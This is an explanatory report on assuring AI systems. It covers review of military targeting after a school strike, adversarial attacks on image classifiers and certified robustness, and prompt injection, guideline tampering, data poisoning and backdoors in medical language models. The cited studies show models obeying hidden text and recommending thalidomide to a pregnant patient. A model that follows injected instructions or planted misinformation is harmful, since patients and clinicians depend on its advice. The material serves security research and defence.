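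Human approval may have added little. The nurse with a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but a commander mostly sees the site through the same records that produced the recommendation. Suppose that three reviewers each overlook a bad target one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it only one time in a thousand. But if all three check the target against the same outdated entry, they will all approve it, and the second and third reviews add no protection. Automation bias, which researchers have also measured in experiments with doctors, would make reviewers even less likely to catch errors. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage deference.

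"Outdated intelligence" may not fully explain the strike. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall between the school and the base was up by 2016 at the latest, so the old imagery may well have shown a separate building with its own entrances, while the attached label still described a naval facility. If so, newer imagery might not have saved the school unless someone also looked at it and questioned the label.

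Such errors can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

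### How long could anyone look?

The military has not published how many people reviewed targets. The table is therefore based on the assumption that a given number of review teams work around the clock in shifts, without breaks or other duties, and look at each target once.

| Review teams | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
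| 10 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

To check a target properly, a team would open a recent satellite image, compare it with the database entry, search a public map and look for notes in other intelligence tools. If that takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 500 hours of team time, or 21 teams working day and night. Checking 5,000 a day would take 104 teams.

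These figures probably overstate the time pressure on the first day, because planners can review fixed targets before a war starts, and Central Command did review targets beforehand. Twenty teams working 12 hours a day for ten days would have had 2 hours 24 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, which is plenty of time to find a school with a website. If the staffing was similar, lack of time can't be the whole explanation, and the reviewers' instructions and sources were a larger part of the problem. Time pressure is a more convincing explanation for targets chosen later in a campaign, when there is no long planning period.

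### Testing rules in 2025 and 2026

American military testing traditionally has two parts. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification, and operational testing has typical users work with it in realistic conditions. Operational testing is more likely to expose the risk of an accident like Minab. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions. Software that only advises a commander does not clearly fall under this rule, because a human formally selects the target.

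Kane and Chaudhry describe the older approach to AI as "test now, deploy forever". It suited narrow systems that do one task and stay fixed, but language models do many tasks, and their makers replace them every few months.

An executive order on faster acquisition in April 2025 and the White House's AI Action Plan in July 2025 pushed the military to adopt AI sooner. In January 2026, the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring, but not tests that Congress has written into law. The strategy also required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release.

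The strategy came out less than seven weeks before the strike on Minab, and there is no public evidence that the board waived a test of Maven. The target database had been neglected for much longer. By 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had flagged long-standing deficiencies in it.

Policy did not become more cautious after the strike. On 1 May, following a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and again set a one-month deadline for new models. One of the memorandum's four pillars was assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful.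 But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to provide it and allocated no money for it.

A thirty-day deadline leaves little time for testing. By a rule of thumb, testers would need about 3,000 cases with no failures to show that a system passes fewer than one bad target in a thousand, which means running 100 cases every day for a month. Someone also has to establish what each site really is. Reusing a secret set of cases for each new model would make the deadline more realistic, but testers would have to build the set first. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation infrastructure and workforce to match the growing number of suppliers.

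The FDA treats urgency as a reason to regulate medical decision support more strictly, whereas the Pentagon has treated it as a reason to shorten software review.

### The case for speed and the case against

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is a serious argument for mobile targets, because a missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, while a crew is still waiting for another satellite image. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the 30-day deadline, but they think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have been removed long ago.

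More AI could also have helped at Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for human review. This check would take few resources, and software can run it on all 1,000 targets without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

However, the argument for speed is much weaker for buildings. The school had stood in the same place for over a decade, so it would still have been there after another hour of checking. A commander may want to hit fixed sites on the first day to keep the advantage of surprise, but that is a reason to finish the checks before the war or leave doubtful sites for the second day.

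Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that mistakes will happen because there is so little time to review intelligence. He also argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. There is some evidence for this in the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, the program behind the system, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported testimony to Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

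The critics have the stronger argument on fixed targets. But they have not shown that slower software would have saved the school, since a slower process could have relied on the same outdated entry.

### What a test would have to include

If an independent body had certified Maven's models before the war, it could have tested how often the image model recognises a launcher, whether the language model copies coordinates accurately, and how both behave when images are blurred or records are incomplete. The results could all have been excellent and still accurate on 28 February. But the certificate would not have covered the age of the database, the analyst's note in an unconnected tool or the optional vetting, because these lay outside the models.

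A test of the whole process would have to cover the databases, the reviewers and the commander who approves targets, as well as the software. In an exercise, testers could plant sites that the database lists as military but that have since become schools or clinics, and count how many are approved. A testable claim, using invented numbers, might be that the process rejects at least 99 per cent of such sites and wrongly rejects no more than 5 per cent of valid targets, when entries are up to ten years out of date and staff handle 1,000 targets a day. To support the 99 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to plant about 300 sites and see all of them rejected.

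Testers should repeat the exercise at 100, 500 and 5,000 targets a day. If reviewers catch nearly every planted site at 100 but only half at 5,000, the military has learned the pace at which their approval is no longer a reliable check, and can write that limit into the system's operational domain.

Data freshness needs its own requirement. The age of an entry is easy to measure, but people can reset the date without looking at the site, so testers should check when someone last confirmed the site's use from a source outside the database. They could also enter a note like the one from 2019 in a connected intelligence tool and see whether it reaches the commander. If it appears as a warning, they should record whether it stops the strike or a busy officer can dismiss it with a click.

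An enemy can exploit the same weakness, altering a database entry to send a missile to the wrong building without changing the model. Some of the planted entries should therefore be forgeries made by people who know which checks the reviewers use.

Reviewers in an exercise who expect planted schools will look harder for them than reviewers in a war, so the military would also have to check real strikes afterwards. Lewis considers these checks more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them.

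## Image classifiers under attack and their guarantees

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a hospital uses one to sort chest X-rays into "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung", so that a radiologist sees the urgent ones first. An attacker with access to the hospital network adds a faint pattern to the X-ray of a patient whose lung has collapsed. A radiologist would see no difference between the two images, but the model labels the altered one "no collapsed lung", so the patient waits for hours.

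Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They have known since 2013 that neural networks, which most modern image classifiers use, are vulnerable to such changes. (Attackers can do something similar to language models by changing words instead of pixels.) Many defences proposed in the following years seemed strong but failed when someone tested them with well-designed attacks. Some researchers therefore turned to proofs that no small change can alter the model's answer, but they disagree about how much security such a proof provides.

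### How an attacker finds the change

To a computer, a greyscale X-ray is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Call the original image *x*, the altered image *x′*, and the class that the model assigns to an image *f*(*x*). The attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the class:

minimise ‖*x′* − *x*‖ over all images *x′*, subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

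Researchers measure the distance between the two images, ‖*x′* − *x*‖, in several ways. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that changed. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ0 distance is 2, the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4.

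Attackers often fix a maximum distance from the original image and search for the most damaging image within it. The standard method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a wrong class more likely. If the image has moved too far from the original, the attacker pulls it back to the permitted distance. The attacker repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

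A simple model shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to mislead a classifier. Suppose the score for "collapsed lung" is a weighted sum of 50,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score can reduce it by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 points. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02 points. A test with random noise would therefore make this model look very stable.

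### Defences that passed their designers' tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model and the defence, but offered no proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless for the attacker's search but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially, while staying within each paper's threat model.

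One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Changing the pixel to 0.67 leaves the code the same, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the model's answer, but computed the gradient as if the code changed smoothly. This gradient was slightly wrong but still good enough to find adversarial examples.

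Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random version is a poor guide to the next, so Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over many versions. The designers of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible".

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
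|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients. Developers attack the model during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it kept 47 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Even this defence, the best in the group, was about half as accurate under attack as an undefended model is on unaltered photographs (95 per cent). Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered its accuracy under attack. The designers reported 80 per cent accuracy for the combination, but the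 new attack reduced it to 30 per cent.

By 2020, nearly all designers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined. Many designers had reused an attack built against an older defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences. But all of the papers presenting these defences had passed review at leading conferences, and in all but one case the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

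### Why surviving an attack proves so little

Suppose a tester attacks a classifier on 100 X-rays that it reads correctly. One attack changes the answer on 20 of them and a second on 30, with 10 images in both groups. Together the attacks change 40 answers, so the classifier is robust on at most 60 images. A better attack could reduce that figure to 10, but none could raise it. Testing with known attacks therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

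A certifier who relies on attack tests should therefore require adaptive ones, preferably from people who did not build the defence. The certifier can also look for signs that the tests were too weak. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because they could replace the whole image, so if such an attack succeeds on only 70 per cent of images, something is wrong with the attack. The tests are also suspect if an attacker without access to the model's internals does better than one with access, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.

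Adaptive attacks are becoming easier to automate, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they could not be automated because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that attacked published defences without human help. One agent broke 13 per cent of the real defences, and another with a stronger language model broke 21 per cent. Language models have improved a great deal since those tests in March 2025, so a certifier should assume that an attacker without specialist knowledge can now attempt an adaptive attack.

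### How randomized smoothing produces a guarantee

A proof covers every change within a stated distance, including future attacks within that distance. Exact verification, which engineers have applied to small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, does not scale to large image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built a new classifier from a network's votes on noisy copies of the image, rather than analysing the network itself.

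The procedure for one X-ray has five steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the typical size of the random change to each pixel. Train the network on noisy images, because it will have to classify them.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the X-ray and let the network classify each one. The most frequent class becomes the candidate answer.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
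4. From that count, compute a lower bound *p*A on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the candidate class. Take *p*B = 1 − *p*A as the upper bound for any other class.
5. If *p*A is above one half, return the candidate and a radius *R*. Otherwise abstain.

The formula for the radius is

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 because 99 per cent of the curve lies below 2.326. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier, meaning the vote over all possible noisy copies, gives the same answer for every image closer than *R* in ℓ2 distance.

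Suppose σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "collapsed lung". The lower bound is then *p*A = 0.99, so *p*B = 0.01 and

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The noisy copies form a wide cloud of points around the X-ray, and changing the X-ray moves the whole cloud by the same distance. The formula works because a small change leaves the old and new clouds overlapping heavily, so most of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, the attacker moves the cloud straight towards images that the network classifies differently. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winning class then keeps at least Φ(2.326 − *d*/0.5) of the votes after a change of size *d*. It keeps at least 91 per cent after a change of 0.5, and could lose its majority only if the change reaches 1.16.

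The proof makes no assumptions about the network, however large or complicated, or about the attacker's skill. But the radius is small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly across an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 1.16 allows each pixel to shift by only about 1.3 of the 255 grey levels.

### Confidence, abstentions and lost accuracy

Sampling can give an unrepresentative vote. Cohen and colleagues set the confidence at 99.9 per cent, so the procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a radius that is too large. A hospital that ran it on 100,000 scans a year could expect up to 100 false guarantees a year. The diagnosis can still be right when the guarantee is false. An attacker cannot plan for a false guarantee as long as the hospital draws new noise every time.

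For routine predictions without a radius, 100 noisy copies can be enough. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. In decision support an abstention is fairly harmless because the radiologist can read the X-ray without the model's advice. However, Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make the vote close. An attacker who did this to every X-ray could make the model useless without causing any wrong answers.

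The noise also lowers accuracy. The smoothed classifier correctly classified 67 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, but only 44 per cent with σ = 1.0. The loss could be worse for X-rays where the sign of disease is a thin line at the edge of the lung, because heavy noise may hide that line while leaving a dog in a photograph recognisable.

Researchers compare methods by guaranteed accuracy (they call it certified accuracy), the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least a given radius. The table gives this share for ImageNet in per cent, with radii measured as ℓ2 distances.

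| Method | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | – | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Denoising before the vote, σ = 0.5 | 74 | 64 | 52 | 35 | 0 |
| Denoising before the vote, σ = 1.0 | 56 | 48 | 37 | 29 | 24 |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 74 | 61 | 48 | 34 | 17 |
| Network with limited sensitivity, no noise | 41 | – | 22 | – | – |

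The three middle rows come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). Denoising means that an image-generating model removes most of the noise before the network classifies each copy. The paper's own method chooses a noise level for each image, and the paper reports a 17.1 per cent gain at radius 1.0 over another method that varies the noise. The older method with a fixed σ of 0.5 is still better at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. It guarantees nothing at 2.0, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies supports a radius of only about 1.6.

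The last row comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. The gap between the top two scores therefore gives a safe radius. This guarantee holds with certainty and needs no voting. Even when enlarged to about two billion adjustable settings, the network guaranteed a correct answer for only 22 per cent of images at radius 1.0.

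Guaranteed accuracy at radius 1.0 has risen from 37 to 52 per cent since 2019, but the classifier with the highest figure is still wrong, or has no guarantee, on nearly half of the images. Hu and colleagues mention medical imaging as a use where failures could have severe consequences. Both they and Sun's team tested on everyday photographs, though, so a hospital can't assume that the same percentages hold for its X-rays.

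### Does a guarantee make the model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, because a wrong answer can have a guarantee too. Similarly, a ward alert that scored every patient low would pass a stability test. An attacker can even alter an X-ray so that the wrong answer is stable, and the hospital would then receive a wrong label with a valid guarantee. The hospital cannot tell from the radius whether someone has already tampered with the image.

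The guarantee may also fail to cover changes that people would barely notice. If the scanner operator tilts the patient slightly, or an attacker rotates the image by two degrees, nearly every pixel changes and the ℓ2 distance is very large, although a radiologist would read the image in the same way. Even for faint pixel patterns, the radius can be too small. Shifting every pixel of a 224 by 224 X-ray by 0.031, the limit in several of the 2018 tests, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.9, six times the radius in the worked example. Athalye and colleagues regard images that differ this little as visually identical. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are larger than the guaranteed distance but hard to see. The altered image still receives a guarantee, but for the wrong class.

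The guarantee also applies to one image at a time, so each new X-ray needs its own radius. A certifier can measure guaranteed accuracy on a sample, but the result has the usual weaknesses of a sample statistic. If 37 per cent of 500 X-rays pass, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and distribution shift can make the figure wrong at another hospital.

Computing time is a more practical objection. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a single graphics card. At that speed, 500 X-rays a day would take more than 15 hours. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports about three minutes per image for smoothing. Newer graphics cards help, and a hospital could divide the copies among several, but it would still have to run the network thousands of times for each patient.

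Cullen and colleagues worry most about how people will use the guarantee. A buyer who hears "certified" and "guaranteed" may decide that no other protection is necessary, even though the guarantee does not protect against threats such as backdoors. Cullen and colleagues call this security theatre. They also warn that attackers who can see the radius learn where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

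### The defenders' reply

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) give a good answer to part of this in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, where they explain what a guarantee on a possibly altered image establishes. Suppose the hospital receives an X-ray and computes a radius of 1.16 around it, within which the classifier's answer is guaranteed not to change. If an attacker moved the image by less than 1.16, the original lies inside that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the limit, but there is still dispute about whether real attackers do and whether buyers will understand the condition.

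The limit is partly justified in a hospital because a radiologist may notice a heavily altered X-ray. But the guarantee would then have to cover every change a radiologist would miss, and current radii are too small for that. An attacker who can edit files could also swap in another patient's X-ray, which would look natural. A digital signature that the scanner adds to each file would detect both kinds of tampering if they happened after signing, and would probably protect the hospital better than a larger radius.

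Researchers have also adapted smoothing to rotations and other deformations, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends it to semantic changes, which affect an image's meaningful features. Each extension still needs someone to define the permitted changes in advance.

These guarantees are also starting to need less computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes limited-sensitivity networks, which provide a radius after a single run. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the voting with a calculation and reports speeds up to 494 times higher on small devices. However, the calculation treats the network as approximately linear near the image, so a certifier would have to check how good that approximation is before relying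 on the radius.

Zargarbashi and colleagues train a fast check to replace the slow one and limit how often it wrongly approves an image. In their ImageNet test, at the small radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing guaranteed 70 per cent of answers with 2,000 runs per image. The fast check approved 56 per cent, with one run for the check and 50 to choose the answer. Its limit on wrong approvals was 5 per cent on average over future images, which could mean up to 50 successful attacks for every 1,000 X-rays. The rate could be much higher for a rare disease, even if the average holds, so using the fast check for urgent medical decisions would sacrifice a lot of protection for speed.

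Some defenders reject the idea that small pixel changes are the main danger. Brau (2025), in *Certification of Adversarial Robustness*, suggests that tests with such changes may exaggerate the threat, and that a stand-alone model may never make a critical system safe. This supports Cullen and colleagues' advice to treat the guarantee as one part of a hospital's security. They accept the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect the harm from misleading presentation to outweigh the benefit. They offer little evidence about how buyers react, so that prediction is weaker than their technical points. Clear wording could prevent much of the harm they fear.

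### What a certifier could write

The certificate has to identify the smoothed classifier, because the guarantee does not apply to the network inside it. It must also state the noise level, the type of distance and the chance that the guarantee is false. The noise is part of the proof, so the radius does not measure how often ordinary disturbances cause errors. If the hospital's software uses fewer noisy copies of each image for everyday predictions than certification did, the certifier should add that the software may abstain within the radius.

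In the worked example, a certifier could truthfully write: "Our procedure found that version 2.3 of the smoothed classifier (σ = 0.5) assigns the class 'collapsed lung' to chest X-ray 4417, as received, and to every image less than 1.16 away from it in ℓ2 distance. The procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of giving a false guarantee, and it does not check whether the class is correct."

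## Language models that give medical advice

The guarantees for X-ray classifiers depend on an exact measure of how much an image has changed, and medical text has no equally useful measure. Counting changed words doesn't work, because deleting "no" from "no penicillin allergy" should change the prescription, but rewriting the whole record in another style should not. The evidence about language models' medical advice therefore comes from experiments.

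### From a chatbot to decision support

Suppose a doctor asks whether a pregnant patient with nausea can take a certain drug. The software fetches the patient's record and searches a library of guidelines for relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It combines the developer's instructions, the record, the passages and the question into one text, called the prompt. The model continues this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the doctor reads the continuation as an answer.

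*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a commercial product that transcribes a consultation as it happens, draws on a library of more than 1,000 guidelines and shows the doctor a changing list of possible diagnoses. Its maker, Medsys, controls the guidelines and the prompt, but the product runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, general-purpose models that OpenAI controls and Medsys did not train further.

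Combining instructions and data in one text creates a security problem called prompt injection, in which the model treats part of a document as an instruction. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to approve the application. Older software has a similar weakness, SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form. Developers can fix that by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains that this separation isn't possible in language models, because they process both instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. He thinks developers may never eliminate the problem.

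Attackers have several ways into a medical assistant, and ordinary mistakes can enter at the same points:

| Entry point | Mistake | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages with outdated advice | False articles published for developers to collect |
| Model | A supplier's update that makes answers worse | Edits to the model's internal settings |
| Patient record | A typing error or a test that does not exist | A planted detail or hidden instruction |
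| Retrieved documents | A withdrawn guideline still in the library | A changed dose or a deleted warning |
| Question on its way to the model | Dictation software that mishears a drug's name | A browser extension that adds hidden text |
| Doctor reading the answer | Too much trust in a wrong answer | Invented evidence that makes the answer persuasive |

### Hidden instructions and altered guidelines

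*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models on 12 scripted conversations with patients. In half of the runs, a program added hidden text to the message in which the patient asked for treatment. Some of the hidden text steered the model towards red ginseng or an opioid. For the most dangerous drugs, the hidden text included invented studies or guidelines.

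The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with hidden text and in 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the 108 conversations with hidden text, they still made it after the patient asked about safety. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant model. It never recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to the pregnant patient, while the other two models always did.

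Lee and colleagues then tried a refined attack on three flagship models of October 2025, using only the thalidomide case. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the dangerous advice in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave it in four of five. None of the models gave it in 15 conversations without the attack. These results show that the attack can work on a strong model, but 15 attempts on one case are far too few to estimate how often it would work across medicine. Newer models have since replaced all three.

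The study's main test simulated malicious code in the user's browser that rewrote the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could often rewrite the answer on the screen as well, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. The study is therefore much better evidence of what models do with injected text than of how easily an attacker can deliver it.

Attacking through documents may be easier, because an attacker needs to change only something the software will retrieve. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 invented hospital cases. For each case, the model had to choose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful or misleading change. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6 per cent of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

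The models did worst on the changes most likely to hurt someone. When the altered copy lacked a drug warning, they chose it 62 per cent of the time. The failure rate was 54 per cent for wrong doses and 55 per cent for missing allergy information. It was 12 per cent when the change only marked the guideline as an outdated version.

Many of these choices depended on the order of the excerpts rather than their medical content. Models picked the first excerpt in 73 per cent of decisions, so their accuracy was 82 per cent when the genuine excerpt came first and 37 per cent when it came second. A developer could run each comparison in both orders and have a person review any case in which the model's choice changed. But a real library may contain only the altered guideline, leaving nothing to compare it with.

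### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before anyone builds the medical product, by publishing false articles where developers collect training text. Alber and colleagues simulated this in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, using a popular collection of training text called the Pile. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, reports that corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful answers to prompts written to elicit them.

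The increase is small next to the effect of hidden instructions, but it would reach every product built on the model. It would also be hard to notice, because the poisoned models did as well as before on standard tests. The percentage may overstate how hard poisoning is. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a medical model whatever the size of the dataset, in which case adding more clean data would not weaken the attack.

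Alber and colleagues proposed a screen that compares the model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, and 81.3 per cent of its alarms were correct. At those rates, for every 1,000 harmful passages, it would miss 81 and raise about 211 false alarms. The share of correct alarms would be lower in ordinary use if harmful passages were rarer, as happens with sepsis alerts. The screen also can't confirm relationships missing from the database, which is a problem for new drugs.

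Someone with access to a finished model can alter it directly, without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's internal settings, while its performance on other medical tasks stayed about the same. A hospital that runs its own copy could check the file's digital fingerprint against the supplier's, which would reveal changes made after release but not poisoning that happened before it.

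### False details in the case

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented test, physical sign or disease, and gave them to six language models. They counted a response as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail. Failure rates ranged from 50 to 82 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, lead author Mahmud Omar describes models "offering confident explanations for non-existent conditions".

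Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the average failure rate from 66 to 44 per cent. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it fell from 53 to 23 per cent. Making the output less random had no significant effect. The warning is easy to add and clearly worth including, but a certifier should also test how models given the warning handle real rare diseases, because a model that dismissed every unfamiliar term would score perfectly on invented terms but be dangerous for a patient with an unusual illness.

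Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One altered note recommended cold milk for patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. A hurried doctor could write something equally wrong, so the test is relevant to errors as well as attacks.

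### Defences and restricted permissions

Developers have tried to detect injected instructions, mark outside text as data, and train models to ignore commands inside it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against injected instructions and other manipulative prompts. Their adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

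Another approach assumes that some injected instructions will get through and limits what they can do. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL on this principle in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on that system, CaMeL's planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A separate model, which cannot take any action, reads the untrusted documents. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

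Suppose a doctor asks such a system to read a referral letter and book the recommended scan. The letter contains a hidden instruction to email the patient's record to a stranger. The program has no step for sending email, so the record is not sent. The hidden text could still change the type of scan booked, but a rule could block any booking whose details come from an outside letter until the doctor confirms them.

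*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for models that use tools, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

These are good results for software that books scans or handles records, but they help much less with advice, where the words themselves can cause harm. If a guideline in the library falsely states that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the reading model can pass that sentence on to the doctor in the answer without breaking any rule. The software could label the sentence with its source, but that helps only if the doctor checks it. More broadly, David C recommends avoiding language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

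### Results on 2026 models

Newer models can be much harder to attack, but the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent.

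If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, attackers would reach a 79 per cent success rate after eight attempts. They needed 200, which suggests that attacks succeed easily on some tasks and almost always fail on others. An average over single attempts would not show this difference, and a persistent attacker would look for the easy tasks.

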